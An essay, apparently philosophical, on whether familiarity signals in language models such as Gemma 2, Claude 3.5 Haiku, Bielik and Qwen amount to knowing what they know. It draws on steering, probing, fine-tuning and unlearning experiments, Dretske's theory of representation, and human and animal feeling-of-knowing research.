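When the familiarity direction suppressed refusals, the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Adding the refusal direction raised the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes by only five to seven points, from an already high level, and had no effect on the rate for famous ones.

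The experiment shows that the familiarity direction can control refusal, but not that the model ordinarily uses it to decide whether to refuse. Among unfamiliar athletes, the familiarity score without steering predicted Gemma's refusals only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6, even though steering could switch all of these refusals off. Hidden states in the late layers predicted the same refusals with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Something other than familiarity at the middle layers therefore seems to decide many cases.

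Brzezinka states this limit explicitly. The study estimated the directions from the same athletes it tested, 42 in each group, and included no other kind of name. To show that the model's own computation of familiarity leads to its refusals, researchers would need either to intervene on new names, only at the end of the prompt, or to trace the effect through the intermediate steps.

### Values that no name produces

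Steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Its response may then depend on mechanisms it doesn't use when it reads a real name. Gemma 2 2B's replies about Leo Barnhorst became stranger as the steering grew stronger, which suggests something like this happened at the highest strengths.

Activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, reduces this problem by inserting only values from runs on real inputs. Che and Li did this when they swapped values between known and unknown names. Their results are better evidence of what familiarity does in ordinary use than a dramatic result at an extreme strength. But a natural value can still end up in an unnatural combination, because after a swap one part of the hidden state fits a famous player while the rest still fits an unknown one.

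Brzezinka compared the familiarity direction with random directions of the same length. The random directions never produced a refusal, and they garbled every reply at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect. So a push of that size is not enough by itself to make Gemma apologize. The comparison is less informative about suppressing refusals, because the familiarity direction also brought them down to zero, and only the coherence of the replies distinguishes it from a random direction.

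Random controls are also easy to beat. In a space with 3,840 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ from zero by about 0.016. A random vector therefore has almost no component along the direction for any given property. Beating random vectors shows that a direction matters to the behavior, but not what it represents. Directions for rare names or apologies would probably beat them too. A more useful control would test rival interpretations of the direction, for example by steering with the difference between activations for more and less popular people about whom the model knows equally little.

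### Why control leaves the content open

Suppose researchers find a vector that makes a model begin its reply with "I apologize", whatever the question. The vector would completely control whether the model answers, but we wouldn't conclude that it represents ignorance. Galeone and colleagues came close to building such a vector when they produced refusals in Gemma 2 using a direction that points from words like "Yes" towards words like "cannot".

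Harding's other conditions don't exclude this kind of vector, so a state that only triggers refusals could pass all three tests for "this name is unknown to me". In a model that mostly declines questions about unknown names, a state that means "decline now" will carry information about which names are unknown. Removing the state leads to made-up answers, so the model uses it. The state can also seem to misrepresent a name, as when it is active for a famous player and the model declines to answer.

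"This name is obscure" is another possible content, and it would pass for the same reasons. The possibilities come apart only in unusual cases:

| Case | "I do not know this" | "This name is obscure" | "Decline now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure player, fact stored, model answers | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Famous player, fact not stored, model declines | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Unknown player, user asks for a guess, model guesses | Active | Active | Inactive |
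| Famous person, harmful request, model refuses | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Most of the steering experiments ask plain questions about unknown names and count refusals, so all three contents predict the same result.

Biologists have had a similar problem for decades with a state in the frog's brain that responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the movements that catch prey. A frog will also snap at cardboard with roughly the shape and movement of a worm. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about whether the state represents "frog food" or "small moving object", although its causal role is well established. More evidence that the state makes the frog snap would not resolve the dispute.

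Some evidence suggests that the signal in Gemma-4-12B's middle layers does not mean "decline now". In the follow-up study, the model refused between 52% and 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. Yet its internal activity separated famous from invented cities very well. If the signal meant "decline now", Gemma should have declined questions about unfamiliar cities too. Brzezinka attributes the difference in refusal rates to a separate policy of caution about biographies. The argument depends on the same signal covering both cities and people. This is uncertain because probes trained on one kind of name worked much less well on other kinds in Gemma than in Bielik.

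### Recruited for what it indicates

A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings plays no part in breaking it. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to show that a state can have a meaning and effects without having those effects because of its meaning.

Dretske's solution was to look at how the state came to cause the behavior. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the furnace. The cold explains why the strip bends now. Its bending switches on the furnace, instead of ringing a bell, because an engineer wired it that way, and the engineer did so because the bending indicates the temperature. More generally, suppose a state C indicates a condition F and causes a behavior M. On Dretske's account, C represents F in a way that explains M only if C came to cause M because it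 indicated F.

This also explains how a representation can be wrong. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. False information is therefore impossible, but a state recruited to indicate F can fail to do so.

At first sight, the familiarity latents in Gemma 2 look like a good example of recruitment. They exist in the base model, which has little tendency to refuse, and they can influence refusal in the chat model. Chat training could have connected them to refusal, because it adjusts a model's weights to make the example replies more likely. If the examples decline questions about certain names, training will strengthen connections from whatever states are active on those names to an apology. It could readily use a familiarity signal that already existed.

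The Polish models show that familiarity can develop without refusal, which supports part of this picture. Brzezinka compared the 12-billion-parameter version of PLLuM, another family of Polish models, with the model its developers started from. After further training on Polish text, the correlation between the model's familiarity score and a person's or place's popularity on Wikipedia rose from 0.10 to 0.28, but the model still never refused in 1,600 answers. On Dretske's account, such a model has a state that indicates something about names, but training has not recruited that state to control refusal.

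The evidence for recruitment in Gemma 2 is incomplete, however. The signal came first and now affects refusal, but this connection could be a side effect of other changes in chat training. A better test would train two copies of the same base model to decline equally many questions. One copy would be trained to decline questions about unfamiliar names, and the other to decline questions that have nothing to do with familiarity. If the latents came to control refusal only in the first copy, their connection to refusal would depend on what they indicate.

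Training may also have tied refusal to a signal of knowledge, where we would expect a signal of ignorance. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. If training gave those features this role because they indicate that the model can answer, the model has a signal of knowledge that permits answers, and it need not have a signal of ignorance.

Dretske also distinguished functions that come from a designer, like the thermostat's, from functions that a system acquires through its own learning. Chat training has elements of both. Developers decide which replies to encourage, but they don't choose the internal states that produce them. In that respect, training is more like an animal learning to avoid a food that made it sick than an engineer wiring a switch.

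If the latents do meet Dretske's condition, "decline now" can't be their whole content, because they indicated something about names before they had any role in refusal. But it is still unclear what information about names led training to connect the latents to refusal. If every name in the refusal examples was both rare and unknown to the model, the name's rarity and the model's ignorance explain the connection equally well. Developers could separate these explanations by choosing examples based on what that particular model gets wrong. Even then, training might connect refusal to a signal of rarity if rarity predicts the model's mistakes well enough.

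## Whether the signal changes when the stored facts change

A signal that tracks what a model has stored should change when the stored facts change. Comparing famous names with obscure ones can't show this, because a model that has rarely seen a name usually knows little about the person or thing it refers to. This link persists even when developers try to teach new facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when several models were trained further on updated facts, the strongest predictor of whether a model ever learned or kept an update was how often its subject had appeared in the original training data. To separate familiarity from stored knowledge, researchers have to add or remove stored facts.

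### A test that holds the question fixed

To test whether a signal that marks questions as answerable depends on what the model has stored, researchers erase some facts, teach the model others, and then ask the same questions again. The signal passes if it changes for every question whose answer they erased or taught and stays the same for the rest. Steering experiments set the signal and observe the model's answer, so they can't show what the signal depends on.

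Suppose we have 100 questions, each about a different person, and a signal that responds only to whether the name is familiar:

| Name | Fact | Questions | Does the signal match storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stored | 45 | Yes |
| Familiar | Absent | 15 | No |
| Unfamiliar | Stored | 5 | No |
| Unfamiliar | Absent | 35 | Yes |

The signal matches whether an answer is stored on 45 + 35 = 80 questions, and its AUROC is also 0.80. In a random pair of questions, one with a stored answer and one without, the first has a familiar name 90% of the time and the second has an unfamiliar name 70% of the time. The signal therefore ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. It ties with probability 0.34, and half of the ties count, which adds 0.17. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that the model usually represents whether it has an answer stored.

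Suppose we now erase the 45 stored facts about familiar people and teach the model the 35 missing facts about unfamiliar people, without changing how familiar any name is. The model now lacks the answer to every question with a familiar name and has the answer to every question with an unfamiliar one. The signal stays the same on every question, so it is wrong on all 100. A signal that tracked which facts are stored would have changed on 80 questions and would still be right on all 100.

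Only erasing facts or only teaching them can mislead, because a signal could score well without tracking particular facts. If researchers only erase the 45 facts, a signal that marks every question unanswerable after any damage would match what the model stores on 95 questions. If they only teach the 35 facts, a signal that marks every question answerable would match on 85.

The example treats facts one at a time, which the familiarity latents in Gemma 2 often can't do. Gemma 2 computes the hidden state at each token from only that token and the ones before it. In the prompts that Ferrando and colleagues used, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the attribute comes after the name. A latent at the last token of the title therefore has the same value whether the rest of the prompt is about the director or the year of release. At best, it could track roughly how much the model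 has stored about the movie, but not whether a particular fact is missing.

### Familiar names with missing facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a natural example of a case where the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined the same request about Josh Batson.

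Claude recognised Karpathy's name but not the other man's, though both have written papers. That recognition apparently held back Claude's default refusal, because Claude refused when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for known answers strongly enough.

The researchers were unsure how much awareness this showed. They wrote that, beyond telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones, the model may be "simply making a plausible guess of what it is likely to know about". The Karpathy answer fits that description, since a model could be expected to know a well-known researcher's papers.

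However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact was missing. Claude may have stored one of Karpathy's papers and still produced a more famous title. What we count as storage also matters. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recalling a fact from recognising it, and finds that the two abilities emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A signal could therefore correctly indicate that the model would recognise one of Karpathy's papers but wrongly indicate that it can name one.

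Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied this kind of error on a larger scale. They gave the open models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention from the name to later tokens and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. "Chicago" would be one for Obama, who was born in Honolulu, because his name and Chicago often appear together in the model's training data. They called the other wrong answers unassociated. An example is guessing "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person about whom the model has no stored facts.

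Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then tested how well various measures separated each kind of error from the correct answers:

| Measure (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
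| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A subject's popularity, which can be measured without access to the model, detects the unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. A probe that seems to detect a model's mistakes may therefore mostly be detecting obscure subjects. For associated errors, popularity is no better than guessing, and the probes are only moderately better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, rather than whether its answer is true.

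They also trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%.

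Associated errors resemble correct answers internally partly because the researchers selected errors that depended heavily on the name. But they found the same similarity when they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which had played no part in the sorting. The larger limitation is that all these comparisons are between different questions. They show that a familiarity signal is often wrong about particular facts, but not how the signal would respond if the model learned where Obama was born.

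### More facts about the same athletes

Comparing models of different sizes comes a little closer to the test, because the question can stay the same while the larger model has stored more facts. Brzezinka did this with the Bielik models, using the five sampled answers about each of the 42 famous athletes. Under a strict standard, a model got credit for an athlete only if another language model judged all five answers factually correct. A more lenient standard also required five acceptable answers, but it allowed omissions and cut-off sentences while still counting invented major achievements as errors.

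| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs. invented athletes | Athletes correct, strict | Athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The AUROC comes from the better of the two measures of how concentrated the model's activity is. The smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it met the strict standard for none of them. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added a false claim, such as that the soccer player Robert Lewandowski had won a world championship.

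Brzezinka also tested whether internal activity separated the famous athletes a model described correctly from the other famous athletes. The results were inconsistent. In the most evenly balanced comparison, for the smallest model, a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.584. A probe on the largest model reached 0.929, but the error group in that comparison had only nine athletes, and Brzezinka treats the result as suggestive.

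Comparing a model's answers with each other worked better. This method, semantic entropy, groups five sampled answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The result is zero when all five agree and higher when they differ more in meaning. Across all 126 famous, obscure and invented athletes, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Computing it requires no access to the model's internals.

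The Bielik results show that a model can have a nearly perfect signal for familiar names long before it can reliably describe the people who have them. They don't show that the signal is independent of stored facts, because an AUROC near 1 has no room to rise and measures only whether famous athletes score above invented ones. Each famous athlete's score could have risen steadily with the number of stored facts without changing that ranking. The models also differ in more than their knowledge, since the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, is a pruned copy of a larger one.

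### Teaching a model new facts

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, changed the stored facts and checked whether the model's judgments about itself kept up. They asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and computed a score from the probabilities it gave to the two replies:

J(q) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then compared J(q) with whether the model answered q correctly. They call J a functional feeling of knowing and say the term does not imply subjective experience. Because J is a self-report, the study tests a point later on the causal path than the familiarity latents are.

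The researchers first trained seven models on factual questions and answers. They then trained the updated models to judge whether they could answer:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after learning facts | AUROC of J before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
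| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Learning facts raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered the AUROC of the self-judgment in six. Most of the drops were small, and in the two smallest models AUROC had little room to fall because their judgments were close to guessing from the start. The one large drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519 while its accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

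Qwen2.5-3B also underestimated itself more often. Among the questions it answered correctly, the share it had judged itself unable to answer rose from 68% to 86%. We would expect this if the self-judgment lagged behind the new facts. Qwen2.5-32B instead overestimated itself more often. Among the questions it got wrong, the share it had judged itself able to answer rose from 62% to 73%. So the judgments changed, unlike the signal in the example with 100 questions, but they did not follow the change in the facts.

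A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, while the AUROC of its self-judgment fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. After training, the model judged that it could answer almost every question, which was right for about 87% of the trained questions only because it had learned most of the answers.

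The same training also removed some knowledge. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions outside the training set, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6%, yet the model's output still indicated that it could answer nearly all of them. The AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) suggests that such losses occur because the model learns new facts. In its experiments, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as a model learned new facts, but held steady when the training included only facts the model already had.

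How much self-judgment drops depends on the details of training. When Fu and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA training three times with a different batch size, the average AUROC on questions outside the training set was 0.627, which is below the original model's 0.688 but clearly better than guessing.

A lower AUROC is also indirect evidence, because training changes which questions a model gets wrong, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to tell from correct answers. A more informative test would check whether J rose more on the questions that went from wrong to right than on the rest.

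The closest match to the test is a smaller experiment with MEMIT, a method for writing many facts into a model's weights at once. Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts, and accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64%. Performance on ordinary trivia barely changed, so the edit did little damage elsewhere. The AUROC of the self-judgment on the edited facts fell from 0.594 to 0.553, but the drop means little because the earlier figure is based on only about seven correct answers. The later figure is more useful because it compares about 128 successful edits with 72 failures. The model's judgment barely separated the two groups.

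### Why the judgment falls behind, and what restores it

One possible explanation is that models store facts and judge their own knowledge in different layers. To locate the judgment, Fu and colleagues corrupted the tokens naming the subject of a question, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original yes-or-no judgment. Restoration had the largest effect around two-thirds of the way through the network, at layer 20 or 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B for all six wordings they tried. Earlier work with a similar method had located factual associations about one-third of the way through.

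Training Qwen2.5-7B on facts mostly changed its early and middle layers, while training it on self-judgments mostly changed the late ones. If the late layers learned to interpret the earlier layers' hidden states, later changes to the earlier layers could make that interpretation out of date.

But a judgment that forms in late layers may still depend on the facts in earlier ones. The model has to process a question before it can give a yes or no about it, so a late peak is unsurprising either way. Fu and colleagues say that the locations depend on the prompt and the intervention and don't establish a separate mechanism for metacognition.

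The judgment can recover if developers train it as well. Judgment training after the factual training brought the AUROC above its original level in all seven models and preserved nearly all of the gain in accuracy. This could just mean that the model had memorized a new list of questions it can answer. Fu and colleagues therefore designed a method that makes such a list less useful:

1. They train the model on its own sampled answers, correcting only the words that are wrong, and save copies of it along the way.
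2. They record which questions each copy can answer.
3. They train a separate set of weights to predict this for every copy, so the correct judgment about a question can be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one.

On TriviaQA questions outside the training set, the AUROC was 0.603 after the first step alone and 0.770 after all three. A final stage, which rewarded the model for matching its response to its judgment, raised it to 0.809. In a separate small study, one fixed set of judgment weights kept an AUROC above 0.80 for every saved copy, even though the copies differed considerably in accuracy. A fixed estimate of which questions are easy could partly explain that result, because easy questions tend to remain answerable across copies.

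Further updates made the judgment less accurate again. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B three batches of facts in turn. When they trained the judgment weights after the first batch and then left them unchanged, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then to 0.754. Among the questions the model got wrong, the share it judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained the weights after each batch, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 and that share fell to 20%. On two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, self-judgments stayed at chance even after judgment training.

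Even the trained judgment responds to things other than stored facts. Fu and colleagues added short texts before 1,460 questions, excluding any text that contained the answer:

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Related but false sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

A few unrelated words sharply reduced the model's confidence that it could answer, but its accuracy rose slightly. Related falsehoods had the opposite effect. The stored facts did not change, so a judgment that depended only on them would not have changed either.

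The model's judgment also varied with how consistently it answered. Across 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, the average J was 0.413 when its wrong answers varied the most and 0.808 when it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. On these questions, J apparently reflects how readily the model produces one particular answer, whether or not that answer is true.

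### Erasing facts and measuring the latents

All of this concerns self-reports. To test the familiarity latents themselves, researchers would have to change what a model has stored about someone and then measure the latents on the same name. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, while developing a method of unlearning, or making a trained model forget particular information.

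In their main comparison, Yamashita and colleagues used gradient ascent, a common method that trains a model to make the correct information less likely. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B for 20 real people, until the model answered none of the test questions about a person correctly or training reached a fixed limit. They then measured the latents that best separated known people from invented ones. The known-entity latents became somewhat less active on the 20 names, but the unknown-entity latents did not become more active. They conclude that the model still recognised the people internally.

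The latents mostly continue to mark a person as known after gradient ascent stops the model from giving correct answers. This would be evidence that they don't track stored facts if gradient ascent had erased the facts, but it may only have suppressed the answers. To check, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each name, translated it into the 50 words it most strongly suggested, and measured what share came from passages about that person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged. If the facts were still there, a signal that tracked them should have stayed on.

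*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls the same problem superficial unlearning. A model appears to have forgotten something, but some of its attention heads remain active and the information can resurface. A clean erasure test therefore needs evidence that the fact is gone, and that evidence must be independent of both the model's answers and the latents.

Yamashita and colleagues propose a method for changing the signal, and they test how it affects recall. They adjust the model's weights until a person's name activates the unknown-entity latents and no longer activates the known-entity ones. This greatly reduced the share of words related to the person in the middle and later layers. Across 100 people, accuracy on questions about them fell from 81.1% to 46.8%. They stopped training before the model forgot too much else. The result suggests that changing the latents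 by training impairs recall, much as steering them does. It can't show whether the latents would respond to a loss of facts, because the training targets the latents directly.

Some work on unlearning assumes that response. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) considers a fact removed when the model is as uncertain about it as a model trained without it would be. It then treats refusal as a sign of success, on the grounds that a modern chat model that doesn't hallucinate will decline when it lacks an answer. But Bielik wrote confident biographies of invented athletes, which shows that a model can answer without having the facts. If a familiar name is enough to prevent a refusal, a model could also lose a fact about a famous person and keep answering.

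Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers teach a model facts, or edit the facts it has stored, and then measure the entity latents. Such an experiment would need a control, because teaching a model about an unknown player also exposes it to the player's name. Researchers could train one copy of a model on informative sentences about the player, and another on sentences that mention the name equally often but say nothing about the player, such as lists of people at a meeting. If the known-entity latent became equally active in both copies, it would be tracking exposure to the name. If it became more active only in the copy that had learned the facts, that would be evidence that it tracks what the model has stored.

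## Human and animal feelings of knowing that rest on cues

The familiarity signals in language models may track how well a model recognises a name, and only indirectly track what it has stored about that name. Psychologists have studied how people judge whether they know something since the 1960s, and much of their evidence suggests that people also go by familiarity and other cues. The indirect link to stored knowledge may therefore count less against calling the signals self-knowledge than it would if people simply consulted their memory, as we might expect.

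### Hart's memory monitor

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced a method that psychologists still use. A person first tries to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. If she can't, she judges whether she would recognise the answer. She then picks from a list, such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter (an example from Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). If feelings of knowing are accurate, people should pick correctly more often when they judged that they would recognise the answer.

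They did so in both of Hart's experiments, which had 22 and 16 participants. Hart suggested that people have a memory monitor that can detect an item in storage even when they fail to retrieve it. This would save them from searching for items that aren't stored. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it.

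If a model had such a directory, there would be a strong case that it had second-order knowledge, since its signal would change whenever someone added or erased a fact. But the accuracy of people's judgments doesn't show that people have a directory, because a cue that usually accompanies knowledge would also make judgments fairly accurate, in people or in a model.

### Problems that only look familiar

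*What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992) used arithmetic problems to separate familiarity from knowledge. Participants saw problems such as 23 × 27 and had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. The deadline was meant to be too short to find the answer first. Those who chose "retrieve" then had 1.4 seconds to start answering, while those who chose "calculate" had 20 seconds. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations. The problems came up repeatedly, so participants gradually memorised some of the answers.

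In the second experiment, participants practised 18 problems over 200 trials. Half the problems used multiplication and half used an invented operation called "sharp". For two-digit numbers with digits ab and cd, it is:

ab # cd = (a + c) × (b + d) × 3, keeping only the last two digits

Reder and Ritter mixed in some problems that had familiar numbers but the other operation. Someone who had practised 24 × 36, for example, might see 24 # 36, which has a different answer. Participants didn't know the answers to these switched problems, but they chose "retrieve" just as often as for the problems they had practised. Their choices were generally good, and they could usually retrieve an answer when they chose to.

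A switched problem is like a question that asks for a little-known fact about a famous person. The familiar part of the question suggests that the answer is available, and the unfamiliar part has little influence. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with someone else's paper.

However, participants might have mistaken 24 # 36 for 24 × 36, begun to retrieve the old, wrong answer, and based their choice on that partial retrieval. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this possibility by showing some problems often but rarely letting anyone answer them. On about five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the participant chose "retrieve" or "calculate".

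The 20 participants in the analysis knew the answers to only 9.6% of these problems, compared with 25.9% of the ordinary ones. But they chose "retrieve" equally often for both kinds when they had seen the problems for the same total time. Seeing a problem made people more likely to think they could retrieve its answer, even if they had little opportunity to learn the answer.

Schunn and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the choice:

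P(retrieve) = N((A − T) / σ)

A is the activation of the stored problem that best matches the one on the screen, T is the person's threshold for choosing "retrieve", and σ sets how variable the choices are. N is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. Activation depends on how often and how recently the person has seen the problem and its parts. The formula doesn't include the strength of the answer. The operation has little effect because so many problems share it that it passes little activation to any one of them.

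The formula accounted for 85% of the variance in Reder and Ritter's data. That figure fell to 54% when the researchers shuffled each participant's predictions across trials, which left only differences between people. The model also explains why people would compute a feeling of knowing instead of just trying to retrieve the answer. The feeling is a by-product of reading the problem, so it takes no extra effort.

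Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, varied the familiarity of a cue separately from memory for the answer. Participants learned pairs of words, and the first word of each pair later served as the cue for the second. Generating the second word instead of reading it improved recall but did not change participants' feelings of knowing. Rating the pleasantness of the first word in a separate task strengthened their feelings of knowing but did not improve recall.

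So people's memory can improve while their judgment of it stays the same. Similarly, new facts raised accuracy in the models that Fu and colleagues trained, without a matching improvement in self-judgment. In a later experiment with general-knowledge questions, however, exposing people to the answer after they had failed to recall it did strengthen their feelings of knowing.

### How much comes to mind

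Familiarity with the question can explain a judgment made in under a second. When people search their memory for longer, they can also use what they retrieve, such as a first letter or a related name. According to Koriat's accessibility account, a feeling of knowing depends on how much information comes to mind and how easily. The information counts whether or not it is correct, because people can't check it against an answer they haven't found.

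Koriat thought earlier experiments had obscured this by treating right and wrong answers differently. For example, an experimenter might ask which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. If the participant said "Andorra", the experimenter usually moved on, but if she said "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asked whether she would recognise the answer, which gave away that she was wrong. Koriat instead asked for a judgment after every attempt.

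Thirty students at the University of Haifa each memorised 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. They saw each string for one second, spent 18 seconds naming the colors of words, and then reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing for the string if any letter they reported was wrong. Finally, they rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100, then tried to pick it out of eight options.

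| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Correct recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Among attempts with the same number of correct letters, Koriat found that those with more wrong letters generally came with a stronger feeling of knowing and worse recognition, even though these judgments look like the output of a good monitor. In two extreme cases, a student mistakenly reported all four letters of the previous string, and the feeling of knowing averaged 90.

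The ratings still predicted recognition because 88.8% of the letters that students reported were correct. When most of what comes to mind is correct, the amount that comes to mind is a good guide to what a person knows. Koriat concludes that the feeling's accuracy comes more from memory itself than from any ability to monitor memory.

In an earlier study by Koriat, participants matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages, and some items led most people to choose the wrong match. Stronger feelings of knowing accompanied correct answers on items that people mostly got right, but wrong answers on the deceptive items, where most of what came to mind was wrong. Fu and colleagues found something similar in a language model, which was more confident that it could answer a question when it kept giving the same wrong answer.

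### The same objection applied to people

The case against the familiarity signal can be put as an argument:

1. The signal responds to a cue that usually accompanies stored knowledge, and does not read what is stored.
2. A state that rests on such a cue is not awareness of knowing.
3. So the signal is not awareness of knowing.

If people infer what they know from familiarity and remembered fragments, the second premise rules out human feelings of knowing as well. We could accept this and say that people are less aware of their knowledge than they suppose, but "awareness of knowing" would then exclude many of the cases that gave us the idea, including the student who can't recall a date but is sure she would recognise it.

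I think the second premise is false, at least as it stands. We usually say that someone who infers a fire from smoke is aware of the fire, and it's unclear why knowledge of one's own memory should have to be more direct. Still, the experiments concern a narrow range of human self-knowledge, mostly judgments about answers people haven't yet found, so they don't show that we learn about our pains or intentions in the same way.

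Rejecting the premise also doesn't show that the model is aware of anything, because a cue can indicate something without being awareness of it. In the human experiments, familiarity is the cue, and the person's judgment that she could retrieve or recognise the answer is a separate state based on that cue. Researchers have found the cue in Gemma 2 and shown that it affects refusal, but they have not shown that the model makes a judgment between the cue and the refusal. The comparison with people therefore removes one objection to the claim that the model has self-knowledge, but it isn't evidence for that claim.

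In fast decisions, the further state can be hard to find even in people. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In the 19 people they compared, activity between 180 and 280 milliseconds after a problem appeared differed between successful retrievals and trials on which people chose to calculate. This is so early that the choice may begin before the person is aware of making it.

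Koriat (2000) treats the conscious feeling as an important link between automatic processes and deliberate control. In a commentary on that article, Spehn and Reder (2000) replied that people mostly choose strategies without awareness. On their view, we can either accept that metacognition may be unconscious or reserve the word for conscious states and call the fast choice of strategy something else. If we accept unconscious metacognition in people, a model's lack of a conscious feeling wouldn't by itself rule out metacognition in the model. We would still need to say what makes an unconscious choice metacognitive.

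### Monkeys that could decline a test

Researchers who study animals have had to face that question because a monkey can't tell them what it thinks it remembers. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two monkeys a way to show whether they thought they remembered an image. A monkey saw the image and then waited. On two-thirds of the trials, it could then take or decline a memory test. On the rest, it had to take the test. The test showed four images, and touching the one from earlier earned a peanut, while a mistake earned nothing. Declining earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than a peanut.

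The important comparison is between a monkey's accuracy on tests it chose and on tests it had to take. Suppose a monkey remembers the image on 60% of trials and guesses among the four options on the rest. On compulsory tests it will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. On the tests it chooses, it will also be right 70% of the time if it declines at random, but 100% of the time if it declines exactly when it has forgotten.

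Both monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take. They had to decide before the four images appeared, so they couldn't just avoid options that looked difficult. They also declined the test much more often when Hampton had shown no image at the start. Researchers have since given language models a similar choice between answering and declining.

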